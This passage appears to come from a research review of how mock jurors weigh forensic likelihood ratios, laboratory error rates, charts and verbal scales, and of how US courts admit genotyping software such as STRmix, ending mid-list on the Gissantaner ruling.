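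### Combining the two numbers

In 1995, Koehler, Chia and Lindsey tested how mock jurors responded to a random match probability (RMP) of 1 in a billion and a laboratory error rate of 2% or 0.1%. According to Kaye and colleagues, people who heard only the RMP convicted twice as often as people who received more informative statistics, such as the laboratory's error rate or a figure that combined it with the RMP. But Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, cite the same experiment as evidence that a laboratory error rate had no effect on verdicts. Both accounts could be right if the error rate affected verdicts when jurors heard it alone or when the expert had already combined it with the RMP, but had no effect when jurors had to combine the two figures themselves.

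Schklar and Diamond (1999), in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, looked more closely at how people combine the RMP with the laboratory error rate. They gave 219 psychology students a two-page account of a sexual assault trial in which DNA from semen matched the defendant's. The students read one of seven versions of the expert's testimony, which gave one or both figures. In one version, the RMP was 1 in a billion and the false positive probability was 2 in 100. Another version swapped the two numbers. The LR is about 50 either way, so the swap should make no difference to someone who combines them correctly.

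The students combined the probabilities incorrectly and gave the DNA evidence less weight than Bayes' theorem prescribes. This is surprising because every wrong method in the table makes the evidence look stronger. One reason may be that the students considered more than the expert's numbers. Those who thought laboratory errors or deliberate tampering more likely gave the match a different weight from those who did not. If a student puts the chance of tampering at 10% and accepts the 2% error rate, the LR should be about 8.5, not 50, so giving the match that lower weight is not necessarily a mistake.

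Koehler suggests that jurors may also average separate pieces of evidence. In the 1996 experiment, 256 people eligible for jury service read about a rape case in which the victim was "pretty sure" that the defendant was her attacker. A DNA expert warned that there was always room for error and coincidental matches, but gave no error rate. The expert described the match in one of three ways, using a figure of 100 for some participants and 1,000 for others. The size of the figure made no reliable difference.

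| What the expert said about the match | Average estimate that the defendant was the source | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 person in 100 (or 1,000) has this profile | 65% | 21% |
| The match is 100 (or 1,000) times more likely if he is the source | 75% | 35% |
| He is 100 (or 1,000) times more likely to be the source than not | 80% | 41% |

The last statement amounts to a probability of at least 99%, yet the average answer was 80%. The general warning about error may have lowered the estimates, but everyone heard it, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered. Jurors may also have averaged the probabilities suggested by the victim's identification and the DNA. If a juror thinks the identification alone makes it 70% likely that the defendant is the source, and the DNA alone makes it 99% likely, the average is about 85%. But two independent pieces of incriminating evidence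 should make the case stronger than either does alone, and an LR of 100 applied to a prior probability of 70% gives 99.6%.

### Adding an error rate

Nance and Morris ran an experiment with members of an Illinois jury pool in which some groups heard a false positive probability of 1 in 1,000 along with a random match probability of 1 in 40,000. The error rate should have reduced the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to about 980. But where it had a noticeable effect, it made people think guilt was more probable and made them more willing to convict, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

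That response can be reasonable. A juror who hears no error rate has to guess one, and someone who guesses 1 in 20 should treat even an enormous LR as about 20. If the expert says the rate is 1 in 1,000 and the juror believes it, that value should rise to about 980. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio*, note that some measured error rates in forensic science are lower than lay people believe. The Illinois result raises the possibility that hearing a tiny error rate helps the prosecution, whereas the public defenders expected jurors to ignore it.

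Another DNA experiment, reported in Reiser's (2015) master's thesis, *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence*, found almost no effect. Reiser gave 204 people recruited online a case about a theft from an office safe. Only one person's DNA was on the safe, and it matched the defendant's, with an RMP of 1 in 100 million. Half the participants also read that the laboratory declared a false match in about 1 in 100 tests. The other evidence, which included an eyewitness, an alibi and a motive, pointed strongly towards guilt for some participants and towards innocence for others.

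The error rate should reduce the LR from 100 million to 100. Whether that matters depends on the other evidence, as the table shows for two invented sets of prior odds.

| Other evidence | Prior odds | Probability that the DNA is the defendant's, without the error rate | With the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 to 1 | almost 100% | 99.7% |
| Weak | 1 to 1,000 | 99.999% | 9% |

A careful juror could ignore the error rate in the strong case, but in the weak case it should completely change their answer. Yet Reiser found no significant effect of the error rate on verdicts, estimates of guilt or ratings of the DNA evidence in either case. Nearly all the guilty votes came from people who had read the strong case. Most people who read the weak case therefore acquitted despite a match at 1 in 100 million, even when they were given no error rate. They seem to have already doubted the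 match or its connection with the theft.

The experiment had only about 100 people in each half, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in guilty votes. The error rate may also have affected people's confidence in their verdicts differently in the strong and weak cases, but comparisons between individual groups showed no clear differences.

Jurors can respond to doubts about a laboratory when the doubts are described in words. Reiser describes a 2008 experiment by Lieberman and colleagues in which the laboratory had either a good or a bad reputation for reliability. When the cross-examination focused on the weaknesses of DNA evidence, such as contamination, people were less likely to convict if the laboratory had a bad reputation. A bad reputation is a reason to doubt that particular laboratory, whereas Reiser's 1 in 100 was a general error rate.

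### Error warnings for fingerprints and voices

A warning in words can also reduce the weight people give to fingerprint evidence. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, ran two studies in which lay people judged an examiner's testimony. It made little difference whether the examiner simply reported a match or claimed near certainty. But people gave the match less weight when the examiner admitted that it could be mistaken, whether in answer to the prosecution or under cross-examination. The admission had less effect when the examiner's method was described.

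Earlier experiments on other types of evidence had mixed results. Garrett and Mitchell cite a shoeprint study by Koehler in which an expert who volunteered the risk of error was less persuasive, but the same risk had no effect when it was revealed in cross-examination. In a study of hair comparisons by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, neither cross-examination nor a judge's instruction about the method's limitations changed how likely people thought it was that the hair was the defendant's.

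Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, tested error rates and LRs together. They asked 897 people on Mechanical Turk to judge a written case about a convenience store robbery, in which a single piece of forensic evidence linked the defendant to the crime. The experiment varied three things:

- The evidence was a fingerprint or a recorded voice.
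- The expert either declared an identification or gave an LR.
- The judge's instructions either included error rates or were generic.

The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher for fingerprint evidence than for voice evidence. Error rates lowered guilty votes for the fingerprint but not for the voice, perhaps because people already doubted the unfamiliar voice comparison. Garrett and colleagues conclude that error rates matter most for evidence that people assume is highly reliable. If so, error rates should also lower guilty votes for DNA, which has that reputation, but Reiser did not find this effect.

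When the fingerprint expert gave an LR, however, the error rates did not lower guilty votes. People may already have understood from the LR that the identification was uncertain, so the error rate added nothing new. Or they may have found the LR so convincing that they overlooked the error rate, which is closer to what the public defenders fear. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking participants how likely they thought a mistake was. If the LR had made them overlook the error rate, they should think a mistake less likely than people who heard the same rate with a plain identification.

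### High error rates and low ones

If researchers give an error rate to only one group, they can't control what rate the other group assumes. They can avoid this problem by giving everyone a rate and varying its size. In the 2013 experiments by Thompson and colleagues, participants rightly gave lower estimates of guilt and convicted less often when the probability of a false report was higher.

These were also the participants who gave DNA too much weight when laboratory error was likely. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10 and a coincidence is practically impossible. If the probability of a false report is 1 in 1,000, the correct answer is 99%, and if it is 1 in 10, the correct answer is 50%. A juror who answers 95% in the first case and 75% in the second has noticed the higher error rate but is still far too confident in the second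 case.

Thompson and colleagues also explain why earlier experiments with error rates were unlikely to find people overvaluing DNA. The researchers accounted for laboratory mistakes when they calculated the correct answer, but they asked for a probability between 0 and 100%. In the Illinois experiment, a juror who started at odds of 1 to 2 and heard both numbers should have ended at 99.8%. That juror's answer could be at most 0.2 percentage points too high, but it could be far too low. The finding that people undervalue DNA even after hearing an error rate therefore applies mainly to cases where the error rate is so low that the correct answer is close to certainty.

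### When an alibi points to a mistake

A strong alibi can be a better clue to a laboratory mistake than an error rate. In 2011, British police charged Adam Scott with a rape in Manchester after a private laboratory matched his DNA to a sample from the victim. Ribeiro and colleagues recount that his phone records placed him at home in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometres away. Scott spent five months in custody before an investigation found that the laboratory had contaminated the sample with his DNA, which it had from an unrelated incident.

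The alibi matters because it lowers the prior odds. Suppose it lowers them to 1 to a million, and the chance of a mistake that implicates the defendant is 1 in 10,000. Then even if the reported LR is in the octillions, the odds that the DNA is the defendant's are only about 1 to 100, so a mistake is by far the best explanation of the result, even though it was very unlikely before the test.

In their 2020 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues expected jurors to miss this and trust a large LR whatever the alibi. Participants in both experiments read about a murder in which police found DNA under the victim's fingernails and questioned a man called B.M. Half were told that the DNA matched him, with an LR of 5,500 in the first experiment and 5.5 million in the second. The other half were told that the laboratory was still analysing the sample. Each participant also read one of six alibis. In the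 weakest, B.M. first could not remember where he had been and later claimed he had been out for a walk. In the strongest, he was a groomsman at a wedding overseas, and border records and time-stamped photographs confirmed it.

Participants who heard an LR thought it more likely that the DNA was the suspect's and that he was guilty. But the stronger his alibi was, the lower they put the probability of guilt and the higher they put the chance of an error in the DNA analysis. The alibi influenced them more than it influenced people who had not heard an LR, although the overseas wedding alibi accounted for most of this difference. Across the other alibis, the two groups responded about equally to the alibi's strength when they judged guilt.

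People who heard an LR also thought an error more likely than people who did not. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that an LR may make jurors more aware of possible mistakes. The comparison doesn't quite support that, because the other group had only an unfinished analysis, and so no DNA result to doubt. A match with a man who was at a wedding abroad gives jurors a reason to suspect a laboratory error. In the group without an LR, the strength of the alibi had no clear effect on the estimated chance of an error. The suspicion may therefore have come from the clash between the match and the alibi, and a match reported without a number might have had the same effect.

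Jurors estimated about the same chance of an error whether the LR was 5,500 or 5.5 million. Thompson and Newman found lower estimates for stronger evidence, but they compared LRs of 1 million and 100, and 5,500 may already sound big.

Ribeiro and colleagues had based their prediction partly on a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John, in which participants first read weak evidence against a defendant with a partial alibi. They put the probability of guilt at 16% on average, and 3% of them would have convicted him. After they read of a DNA match with an RMP of 1 in 200 million, the average rose to 61%, and 27% would have convicted him. The rise from 16% to 61% corresponds to an LR of only about 8, so the average juror behaved as if an innocent defendant had roughly a 1 in 8 chance of matching, through error or for an innocent reason. That seems cautious for most laboratories, though Ribeiro and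 colleagues describe such people as overly convinced by DNA.

### Past accuracy in place of the ratio

Some researchers would rather tell jurors how often experts have been right in tests than give them an LR. Ribeiro and colleagues compare this with a home pregnancy test. In one trial, the test was positive for 98 of 120 pregnant women and 2 of 120 women who were not pregnant. A woman who tests positive cannot be certain that she is pregnant, but she can judge from these figures how far to trust the test. In a similar trial, fingerprint examiners declared a match for 409 of 444 pairs of prints from the same finger and 3 of 444 pairs from different fingers.

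These accuracy figures also give an LR if the rate of correct matches is divided by the rate of false ones. It is 49 for the pregnancy test and about 136 for the fingerprint examiners. This LR includes the expert's mistakes, as Koehler wanted. But an accuracy rate gives every match the same weight, which is a serious drawback for software that can report an LR of 50 for one sample and an octillion for another.

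In the first of two experiments in the 2022 article, 738 people read about a murder in which a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill matched the defendant's. Half read one of five LRs, and the others read one of five accounts of how accurately examiners had judged 200 test pairs. People's estimates of how likely the fingerprint was to be the defendant's rose much more steeply with the examiners' accuracy than with the LR. Their estimates of guilt rose with accuracy but did not clearly change with the LR. Forgetting can't explain the weak response to the LR, because 92% of the people given one correctly identified it afterwards.

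Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that accuracy figures may help jurors judge the strength of evidence better. The five levels were not equivalent, however, as they acknowledge, and this affects the comparison more than they allow. The table shows how a juror who started at even odds should have responded. (The article gives the highest LR as 550,000 in one place and 5.5 million in another, but the correct probability is practically the same.)

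| Level | Accuracy | LR of a match at that accuracy | Correct probability | LR given to the other group | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 63% | 1.7 | 63% | 55 | 98% |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 75% | 550 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 7.3 | 88% | 5,500 | 99.98% |
| 5 | 99% | 99 | 99% | 550,000 | over 99.999% |

A juror who reasoned perfectly would raise their estimate by 49 points from the lowest accuracy to the highest, but by only 17 points from the lowest LR to the highest. So a steeper rise with accuracy does not by itself show that participants understood accuracy better than the LR. The LR would matter more to a juror with low prior odds. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the correct probability would rise only from 0.1% to 9% with accuracy, but from 0.5% to 99.8% with the LR. Participants gave their estimates only after the expert evidence, so we can't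 tell what their prior odds were.

A second experiment, with 499 people and the same case, tested the two kinds of information together. The LR was 5.5 million, and the examiners' accuracy was either 63% or 99%.

| What participants read | Average estimate that the fingerprint was the defendant's | Average estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| LR only | 84% | 70% |
| 63% accuracy only | 63% | 58% |
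| 63% accuracy and the LR | 66% | 62% |
| 99% accuracy only | about 88% | 71% |
| 99% accuracy and the LR | 90% | 74% |

(For the group that read only the 99% accuracy, the article gives an estimate of 83.67%, identical to the one for the LR alone. The other averages imply about 88%, so the published number is probably a copying mistake.)

People paid attention to accuracy and largely disregarded the LR, although Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted that the LR would make them pay less attention to accuracy. Adding the LR to the accuracy figure did not significantly change estimates of whose fingerprint it was, and it changed estimates of guilt only slightly at most. For an expert who already plans to give an LR, though, the comparison between the first and third rows matters more. Learning that examiners were only 63% accurate reduced the average estimate from 84% to 66%.

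This is roughly how people should respond, because a false match rate of 37% limits the LR to 1/0.37, or 2.7. Participants could see without knowing the formula that an examiner who is wrong so often deserves little trust.

People who read that examiners were 63% accurate gave an average estimate of 63%. That is correct for someone who starts at even odds, but they may instead have copied the accuracy figure, which would commit the false positive fallacy and ignore the rest of the evidence. If the prior odds were 1 to 10, the correct answers would be about 15% for an accuracy of 63% and 91% for an accuracy of 99%. An experiment with a strong alibi could show which explanation is right, because people who copied the figure would give the same answer with or without the alibi.

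### How far the results apply to software

None of these experiments presented its number as coming from genotyping software. Several did not use DNA evidence, and most of those that did gave a random match probability instead of a likelihood ratio.

| Experiment | Evidence | How the expert gave its strength | Information about error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler, Chia and Lindsey, 1995 | DNA | RMP | 0.1% or 2% |
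| Koehler, 1996 | DNA | Frequency, LR or posterior odds | A general warning |
| Schklar and Diamond, 1999 | DNA | RMP | 1 in a billion or 2 in 100 |
| Nance and Morris, 2005 | DNA | RMP or LR | 1 in 1,000 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2013 | DNA | RMP | Varied |
| Reiser, 2015 | DNA | RMP | 1 in 100 |
| Garrett and colleagues, 2020 | Fingerprint or voice | Identification or LR | Error rates from the judge |
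| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020 | DNA | LR | None |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022 | Fingerprint | LR | Accuracy of 50% to 99% |

The Illinois experiment comes closest to a case with genotyping software, but its LR was only 40,000. The difficulty of combining two very different numbers probably carries over to software cases, since it doesn't depend on whether the first number is an RMP or an LR, and it may be worse there. Suppose the LR is 800 octillion and the chance of a relevant mistake is 1 in 10,000. The correct LR is 10,000, but a juror who picked a number halfway between the two by counting zeros would arrive at about 9 × 10^16.

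Jurors are less likely to discount a software result than participants in the 2022 study were to discount the LR for a fingerprint. An error rate of 37% is hard to overlook, while the DNA error rates the public defenders had come across were mostly 0.01% or smaller. The participants who received accuracy figures also read that fingerprint decisions come from "a human examiner, not a computer". Jurors who hear that a computer produced the LR may worry less about human mistakes, although people still collect and label the samples and choose the program's settings.

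Jurors would also need more explanation of an error rate for software than these experiments gave. A laboratory's rate of sample swaps and contamination would not cover differences between programs or settings, but a juror who heard only that rate and the LR might well assume that together they covered everything that could go wrong.

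## Whether explanations, charts or words improve understanding

Few researchers have tested whether an expert can prevent these misunderstandings by telling the jury what a likelihood ratio (LR) means. In 15 of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, mock jurors received the number without any explanation of its meaning, so the presentation may have caused some of their mistakes. If so, a clear explanation, a chart or a plain phrase such as "strong support" should bring their answers closer to the correct ones.

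### An expert who explained the number

The most direct test is the 2025 voice experiment by Thompson and colleagues. Some participants also heard the expert explain what an LR means and how to apply Bayes' theorem to it. The LR was 30 or 3,000, and the other facts of the case made the suspect look either more or less likely to be the speaker.

| | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
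| Participants counted | 232 | 272 |
| Used the LR as Bayes' theorem requires | 7 (3.0%) | 2 (0.74%) |
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |
| Did neither | 194 (84%) | 223 (82%) |

(As before, the counts leave out people who started at even odds and gave the LR itself as their answer.)

The explanation seems to have quadrupled the share of people who used the LR correctly, but only nine people in the whole experiment did so. If the explanation had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. Its effect on how often people committed the prosecutor's fallacy is just as uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of ten percentage points to an increase of two. Thompson and colleagues concluded that they had no convincing evidence of better understanding, which is fair, though their data don't rule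 out a modest benefit.

More discouragingly, the last row of the table shows that more than four in five participants neither followed Bayes' theorem nor committed the fallacy, with or without the explanation. Most people gave the LR too little weight. The test for correct use was strict, because participants had to give the evidence exactly the weight the expert stated. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 3, heard an LR of 30 and answered 8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 would not count as correct, despite probably understanding the idea.

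Thompson and colleagues had doubts about their own explanation. It used an LR of 4 as its example, so participants had to apply the method themselves to the case's LR of 30 or 3,000. The first example also started from even odds, where an LR of 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, so a listener could easily conclude that the LR always equals the posterior odds. Some participants may have learned this fallacy from the explanation meant to prevent it. Morrison and colleagues recommend using the case's own LR and avoiding even odds. For an LR of 3,000, an expert might say that a juror who started with prior odds of 1 to 100 should end with posterior odds of 30 to 1.

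The question format may also have skewed the answers. Participants first said whether the speaker was more likely to be the suspect, more likely to be someone else, or equally likely to be either. The researchers recorded anyone who chose "equally likely" as having even odds and didn't ask them for a number. This probably put more people at even odds than an open question would have.

A better explanation might leave much of the shortfall. People who began with higher odds tended to give the LR less weight, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that they were reluctant to end at extremely high odds. Teaching jurors to multiply won't remove that reluctance, which may be reasonable for a juror who doubts that any forensic method deserves so much trust.

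An explanation can also persuade people without helping them understand. *The Message or the Messenger* reports three studies of mock jurors' reactions to expert testimony, including testimony about DNA from touched objects. In the third, the researchers made the expert's explanation more satisfying without materially changing its content. Participants then credited the expert with more expertise, and those who credited the expert with more expertise were more likely to convict. So researchers can't assume that people understand the LR better because an explanation leads them to give it more weight. They would also need to check that the same explanation lowers the weight people give a small LR.

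### Charts and counts of people

An expert can do the arithmetic for jurors in advance instead of teaching it to them. Nance and Morris gave some participants a chart that listed a range of prior probabilities and the posterior probability for each. The table shows a few rows of such a chart for the LRs in their two experiments.

| Prior probability | Posterior probability, LR of 25 | Posterior probability, LR of 40,000 |
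|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 80% |
| 5% | 57% | 99.95% |
| 20% | 86% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 96% | 99.998% |

The charts did not bring people closer to Bayes' theorem. For the LR of 25, the median weight people gave the evidence was between 4.5 and 9.0 without the chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with it. In the 2005 experiment, the median was 7.0 with or without the chart. That is far too low whether the LR was 40,000, as Morrison and colleagues' review gives it in a table, or 4,000, as the review gives it in its discussion of charts. The 4,000 is probably a slip, because the same table lists a random match probability (RMP) of 1 in 40,000.

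Nance and Morris concluded from their 2005 results that changing how an expert presents and explains the random match probability can reduce the undervaluation of a match without encouraging fallacies that exaggerate it. This may still be consistent with the median of 7.0 for the likelihood ratio both with and without the chart. Their conclusion covers presentation in general, not only the chart, and a median can stay the same while some people's answers improve. But the medians give no reason to credit the chart with the improvement.

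The researchers asked about guilt, not the source of the evidence, so participants had good reason not to copy a number from the chart. Percentages are also a poor format for large LRs. If a chart goes up in steps of five percentage points, its lowest prior above zero is 5%. With an LR of 40,000, the posterior for that prior and every higher one is at least 99.95%. A juror who starts at 0.01%, for whom the prior odds matter most, would find no row to use. With an LR in the octillions, almost any chart in percentages would show 100% for every prior above zero.

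Morrison and colleagues want charts to use odds, so that every row can be worked out by multiplying the prior odds by the LR. One of their reviewers objected that people are more used to percentages, but Morrison and colleagues think the simpler arithmetic matters more. Hicks and colleagues also suggest a short table of prior and posterior odds, which would show jurors that the LR is different from both.

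The 2016 pilot study by Bayer and colleagues had results closer to Bayes' theorem than any other experiment in the review. Some participants saw only an LR, which was 1,000 or 1 million. A second group also saw a scale that translated LRs into words, and a third saw the LR, the scale and a graph linking the number of people who could have committed the crime to the probability that the suspect was the source. In the second and third groups, the median weight given to the evidence had the same order of magnitude as the LR.

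This result is hard to interpret because the weights come from inconsistent answer scales, with eight options for the prior and five for the posterior, which puzzled Morrison and colleagues. Nobody saw the graph without the verbal scale, and the median was already right with the verbal scale alone, so the experiment can't show whether the graph helped. The idea behind the graph still deserves a better test, because jurors may find it easier to say how many other people could have left the DNA than to state prior odds.

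Counts of people can also express the strength of the evidence. In a 2013 moot court exercise, Langenburg and colleagues presented a fingerprint with a likelihood ratio of 250,000 and a random match probability of 1 in 250,000. They added that about 21 people in Minnesota and 28,000 in the world should share its features. Mock jurors answered in phrases rather than numbers, so the exercise doesn't show how much weight they gave the print.

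Research on medical tests gives some support for presenting results as counts. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found that health professionals estimated the probability of disease better when they saw counts of patients instead of probabilities. They understood likelihood ratios least well of all the measures, although this may be because they were unfamiliar with them. Visual aids helped further, but only one study had tested them.

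For DNA software, counts may encourage the defense attorney's fallacy, since a juror who hears that 21 other people could match may dismiss the match. When the LR is enormous, a count is also no easier to grasp than the LR itself. For a clean sample from one person with an LR of 800 octillion, the expected number of other matching people on Earth is about 10^-20. For a mixture, such a count generally can't be calculated from the LR.

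### What "very strong support" leaves out

Many laboratories add a phrase to the number or, in some fields, report the phrase alone. American DNA laboratories have a standard scale of such phrases from SWGDAM (2025), a working group of forensic scientists that recommends DNA laboratory quality standards to the FBI director. This scale uses different words from the European scale for the same likelihood ratios.

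| LR | European scale | American scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weak support | Limited support |
| 50 | Moderate support | Limited support |
| 500 | Moderately strong support | Moderate support |
| 5,000 | Strong support | Moderate support |
| 50,000 | Very strong support | Strong support |
| 1 million or more | Extremely strong support | Very strong support |

"Very strong support" can therefore mean an LR of 50,000 in one place and at least 1 million in another. Neither usage is wrong, because the boundaries are conventions. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* notes that organisations use such scales without published studies to validate the terms, and suggests that the huge LRs from DNA influenced the boundaries. It also mentions a statistical scale on which values from 30 to 100 are "very strong evidence". The same values count as limited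 on the American DNA scale.

SWGDAM's verbal scale uses one phrase, "very strong support", for every LR of 1 million or more, and its own example is an LR of 23 billion. If the prior odds are 1 to 10 million, the probability that the defendant is the source is 9% with an LR of 1 million and 99.96% with an LR of 23 billion. A juror who heard only the phrase could not tell these cases apart. SWGDAM therefore tells laboratories never to give the phrase without the number. It lets them cap the number at a trillion or higher, but warns them not to let anyone mistake the cap for a threshold that proves identity.

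The top phrase on SWGDAM's verbal scale can be too strong once a juror allows for laboratory mistakes. If the chance of a relevant mistake is 1 in 1,000, the effective LR can't exceed about 1,000, however large the reported LR is. The scale describes an LR of 1,000 as moderate support.

Phrases don't make people follow Bayes' theorem more closely than numbers do. In the 2021 experiment by Bali and colleagues, participants gave a median weight below ten to a likelihood ratio of 100, to a random match probability of 1 in 100 and to the equivalent phrase. Phrases do seem to change the kind of mistake people make. Morrison and colleagues describe a possible trade-off in which people who hear a phrase commit the prosecutor's fallacy less often but more often take weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

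The evidence that phrases reduce the fallacy is weak, because the experiments by Thompson and Newman and by Bali and colleagues had sharply conflicting results. If a laboratory follows SWGDAM and gives the number with the phrase, jurors can again misread the number, so any protection the phrase offers may well disappear.

The misreading of weak evidence is easier to reduce. Martire and colleagues found in 2014 that it fell from 64% of participants to 32% when participants saw the whole verbal scale with its numbers. The rate was 38% with a line that had a cross just to the right of the middle, and 13% with the number alone. SWGDAM tells laboratories to print the whole scale whenever they use a phrase from it. It also replaced "weak" with "limited" and asks for an extra sentence explaining that limited support for one proposition is not support for the other. The new word may not help much,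 because the phrase that people misread in these experiments was "weak or limited".

"Strong support" leaves out what an LR compares. A phrase that includes the comparison but no number might keep the advantages of both formats, such as "the findings are much more probable if the defendant contributed than if an unknown person did". None of the 17 papers tested a phrase of this kind. It would have the same problem with boundaries, since "much more probable" also covers different ranges on different scales. Hicks and colleagues regard all such phrases as superfluous for anyone who understands what an LR is, but the experiments suggest that few jurors do.

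### Whole reports and comics

Most experiments isolate one or two sentences of testimony, which may make the wording seem more important than it is in a real case. Bali and Martire (2025) gave participants a complete expert report. Its conclusion was an LR of 1,000, an RMP of 1 in 1,000 or "strong" support, and some versions contained an error rate or weaknesses elsewhere in the report. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much weight they would give the report when deciding whether the suspect was guilty. The format of the conclusion made no difference to these ratings, a result that Kennedy and Champod contrast with earlier studies.

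This result doesn't show whether people understood the conclusions. The three conclusions were meant to be equally strong, so people who understood them all should have given them equal weight. People who skimmed past the conclusion and judged the report by its general quality would have done the same. To tell these groups apart, the experiment would have needed reports with different LRs, such as 10 and 100,000. A rating from 0 to 100 also has no correct answer, so it can't show whether anyone gave the report too much weight.

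*Can science comics aid lay audiences' comprehension of forensic science?* (Baxter, Ridgway and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual mock trial with 106 participants, part of a project the University of Dundee developed with digital artists. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study: Comics Help Jurors Better Understand DNA Evidence*, participants watched an actor testify that the defendant's DNA was on a light switch in the victim's house. They discussed the evidence, gave verdicts, and then read comics about DNA analysis and talked again.

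Before the comics, the most common unanswered question was whether DNA can move from one place to another, which several participants didn't know. Afterwards they understood that it can and discussed how and when the defendant's DNA might have reached the house. Forensic Magazine also reports that people who had only the oral testimony more often misunderstood probability and margins of error.

The improvement in understanding of DNA transfer probably came more from new information than from the comic's drawings. Baxter and colleagues say the expert had not explained transfer clearly enough, so a few plain sentences from the witness might have worked as well. Participants also had a second round of discussion, which alone could have improved their reasoning. A fairer comparison would give one group the facts as a comic and another group the same facts as text, with equal time for discussion.

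Explaining DNA transfer to jurors may be more useful than explaining what the likelihood ratio means, because a juror who doesn't know that DNA can travel on someone else's hand may infer guilt directly from the ratio.

### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment on software results has to use much larger LRs than the earlier studies did. Researchers could combine these LRs with low prior odds and a stated chance of a laboratory mistake, which would keep the correct answer far enough below 100% that participants could overestimate it. The table uses prior odds of 1 to 10,000.

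| LR the expert reports | Correct probability if mistakes are impossible | Correct probability if the chance of a relevant mistake is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 8% |
| 1 million | 99% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 99.999% | 50% |
| 800 octillion | practically 100% | 50% |

In the last column, the correct answer hardly changes after the second row. If jurors treat the largest LR as certainty, their answers should keep rising towards 100%. If they discount every large LR to below ten, as the earlier medians suggest, their answers should stay near 0.1%. Participants would have to say whether they think the DNA is the defendant's before they answer questions about guilt. They would also have to estimate the chance of a mistake, since they may not believe the stated rate. Morrison and colleagues recommend asking the same people for their odds before and after the testimony, and letting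 them give any figure rather than choose from a list.

Morrison and colleagues also recommend testimony on video with a transcript, and an account of how the method performed in tests. For genotyping software, realistic testimony would have an expert describe the mixture, the two propositions and the program's settings, and then face cross-examination. Morrison and colleagues would include as few other case details as possible at first, because details can change people's answers in ways the researchers didn't plan. That seems right for finding out what people understand, but a later experiment should add the details back, since real jurors always hear them.

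Researchers would need about 560 people with the explanation and 560 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 3.0% and 0.74%. A difference like the one between 13% and 17% would take about 1,300 in each group. Jurors who deliberate together influence one another, so eight people on one jury give less information than eight people who answer alone. Dividing two groups of 1,300 into juries of eight would make more than 300 juries, five times as many as in the bank robbery experiment by Kaye and colleagues. Morrison and colleagues suggest starting with individuals online, where large numbers are affordable, and then bringing jury-eligible people together in groups.

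## What courts admit and what they tell jurors

A jury hears a software result only if the judge admits it. In American federal courts, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that can help the judge decide:

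- whether anyone can test the method,
- whether other scientists have reviewed it,
- its known error rate, and whether standards exist to keep errors down, and
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Some state courts use the older Frye test, which requires only that a method be generally accepted. Under either test, the judge decides whether the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about, which is a much lower standard than deciding that a particular likelihood ratio (LR) is right.

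### Eight or nine cells on a gun

The most influential federal ruling on genotyping software is *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), from the federal appeals court that covers Michigan and three other states. A neighbour told police that Daniel Gissantaner, who had a felony conviction, had a gun. Police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to his roommate, and the laboratory concluded that three people's DNA was on it. STRmix estimated their shares at 68%, 25% and 7%, and matched Gissantaner to the smallest share, about 49 picograms (eight or nine cells), with an LR of 49 million.

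The trial judge excluded the result, mainly because the laboratory had not shown that STRmix worked on contributions this small. The appeals court reversed. Sutton pointed to the laboratory's tests on a mixture in which one person contributed 4% of the DNA and on another with only 26 picograms of DNA from the minor contributor, and to similar tests by the FBI.

For the error rate, Sutton relied on a study of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture. STRmix excluded 99.1% of them and wrongly pointed towards inclusion for about 1%, mostly with low LRs. This rate includes errors caused by coincidence and by flaws in the program's model, but not those caused by a laboratory swapping or contaminating samples.

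The study also provides little evidence about an LR as large as Gissantaner's. If the program works correctly, at most one non-contributor in 49 million should get an LR that high. Among 300,000 people, the expected number is at most 0.006, so finding none would be unsurprising even if the program produced such LRs a hundred times as often as it should.

A juror who heard both numbers could easily mistake the 1% for the chance of a laboratory error, which would reduce the LR from 49 million to about 110. But the 1% includes everyone who got an LR just above 1, and the LR already allows for coincidence. The chance of a swap or contamination should limit the LR instead, but Sutton does not estimate it.

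Sutton also found it puzzling that the trial judge trusted STRmix's estimate that the contribution was 7% but not its interpretation of a contribution that small. The two positions are consistent, because software can correctly measure a contribution that is too small for it to interpret reliably, just as a camera's light meter can correctly show that a room is too dark for a good photograph. The later comparison of STRmix with TrueAllele gives some support to the trial judge's worry, since the two programs' results were much less similar for people who had contributed less than 100 picograms.

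The appeals court left a good deal to cross-examination and the jury:

- the false positive rates missing from the laboratory's report on its own tests,
- remaining doubts about very small amounts of DNA,
- whether the laboratory had handled this sample correctly, and
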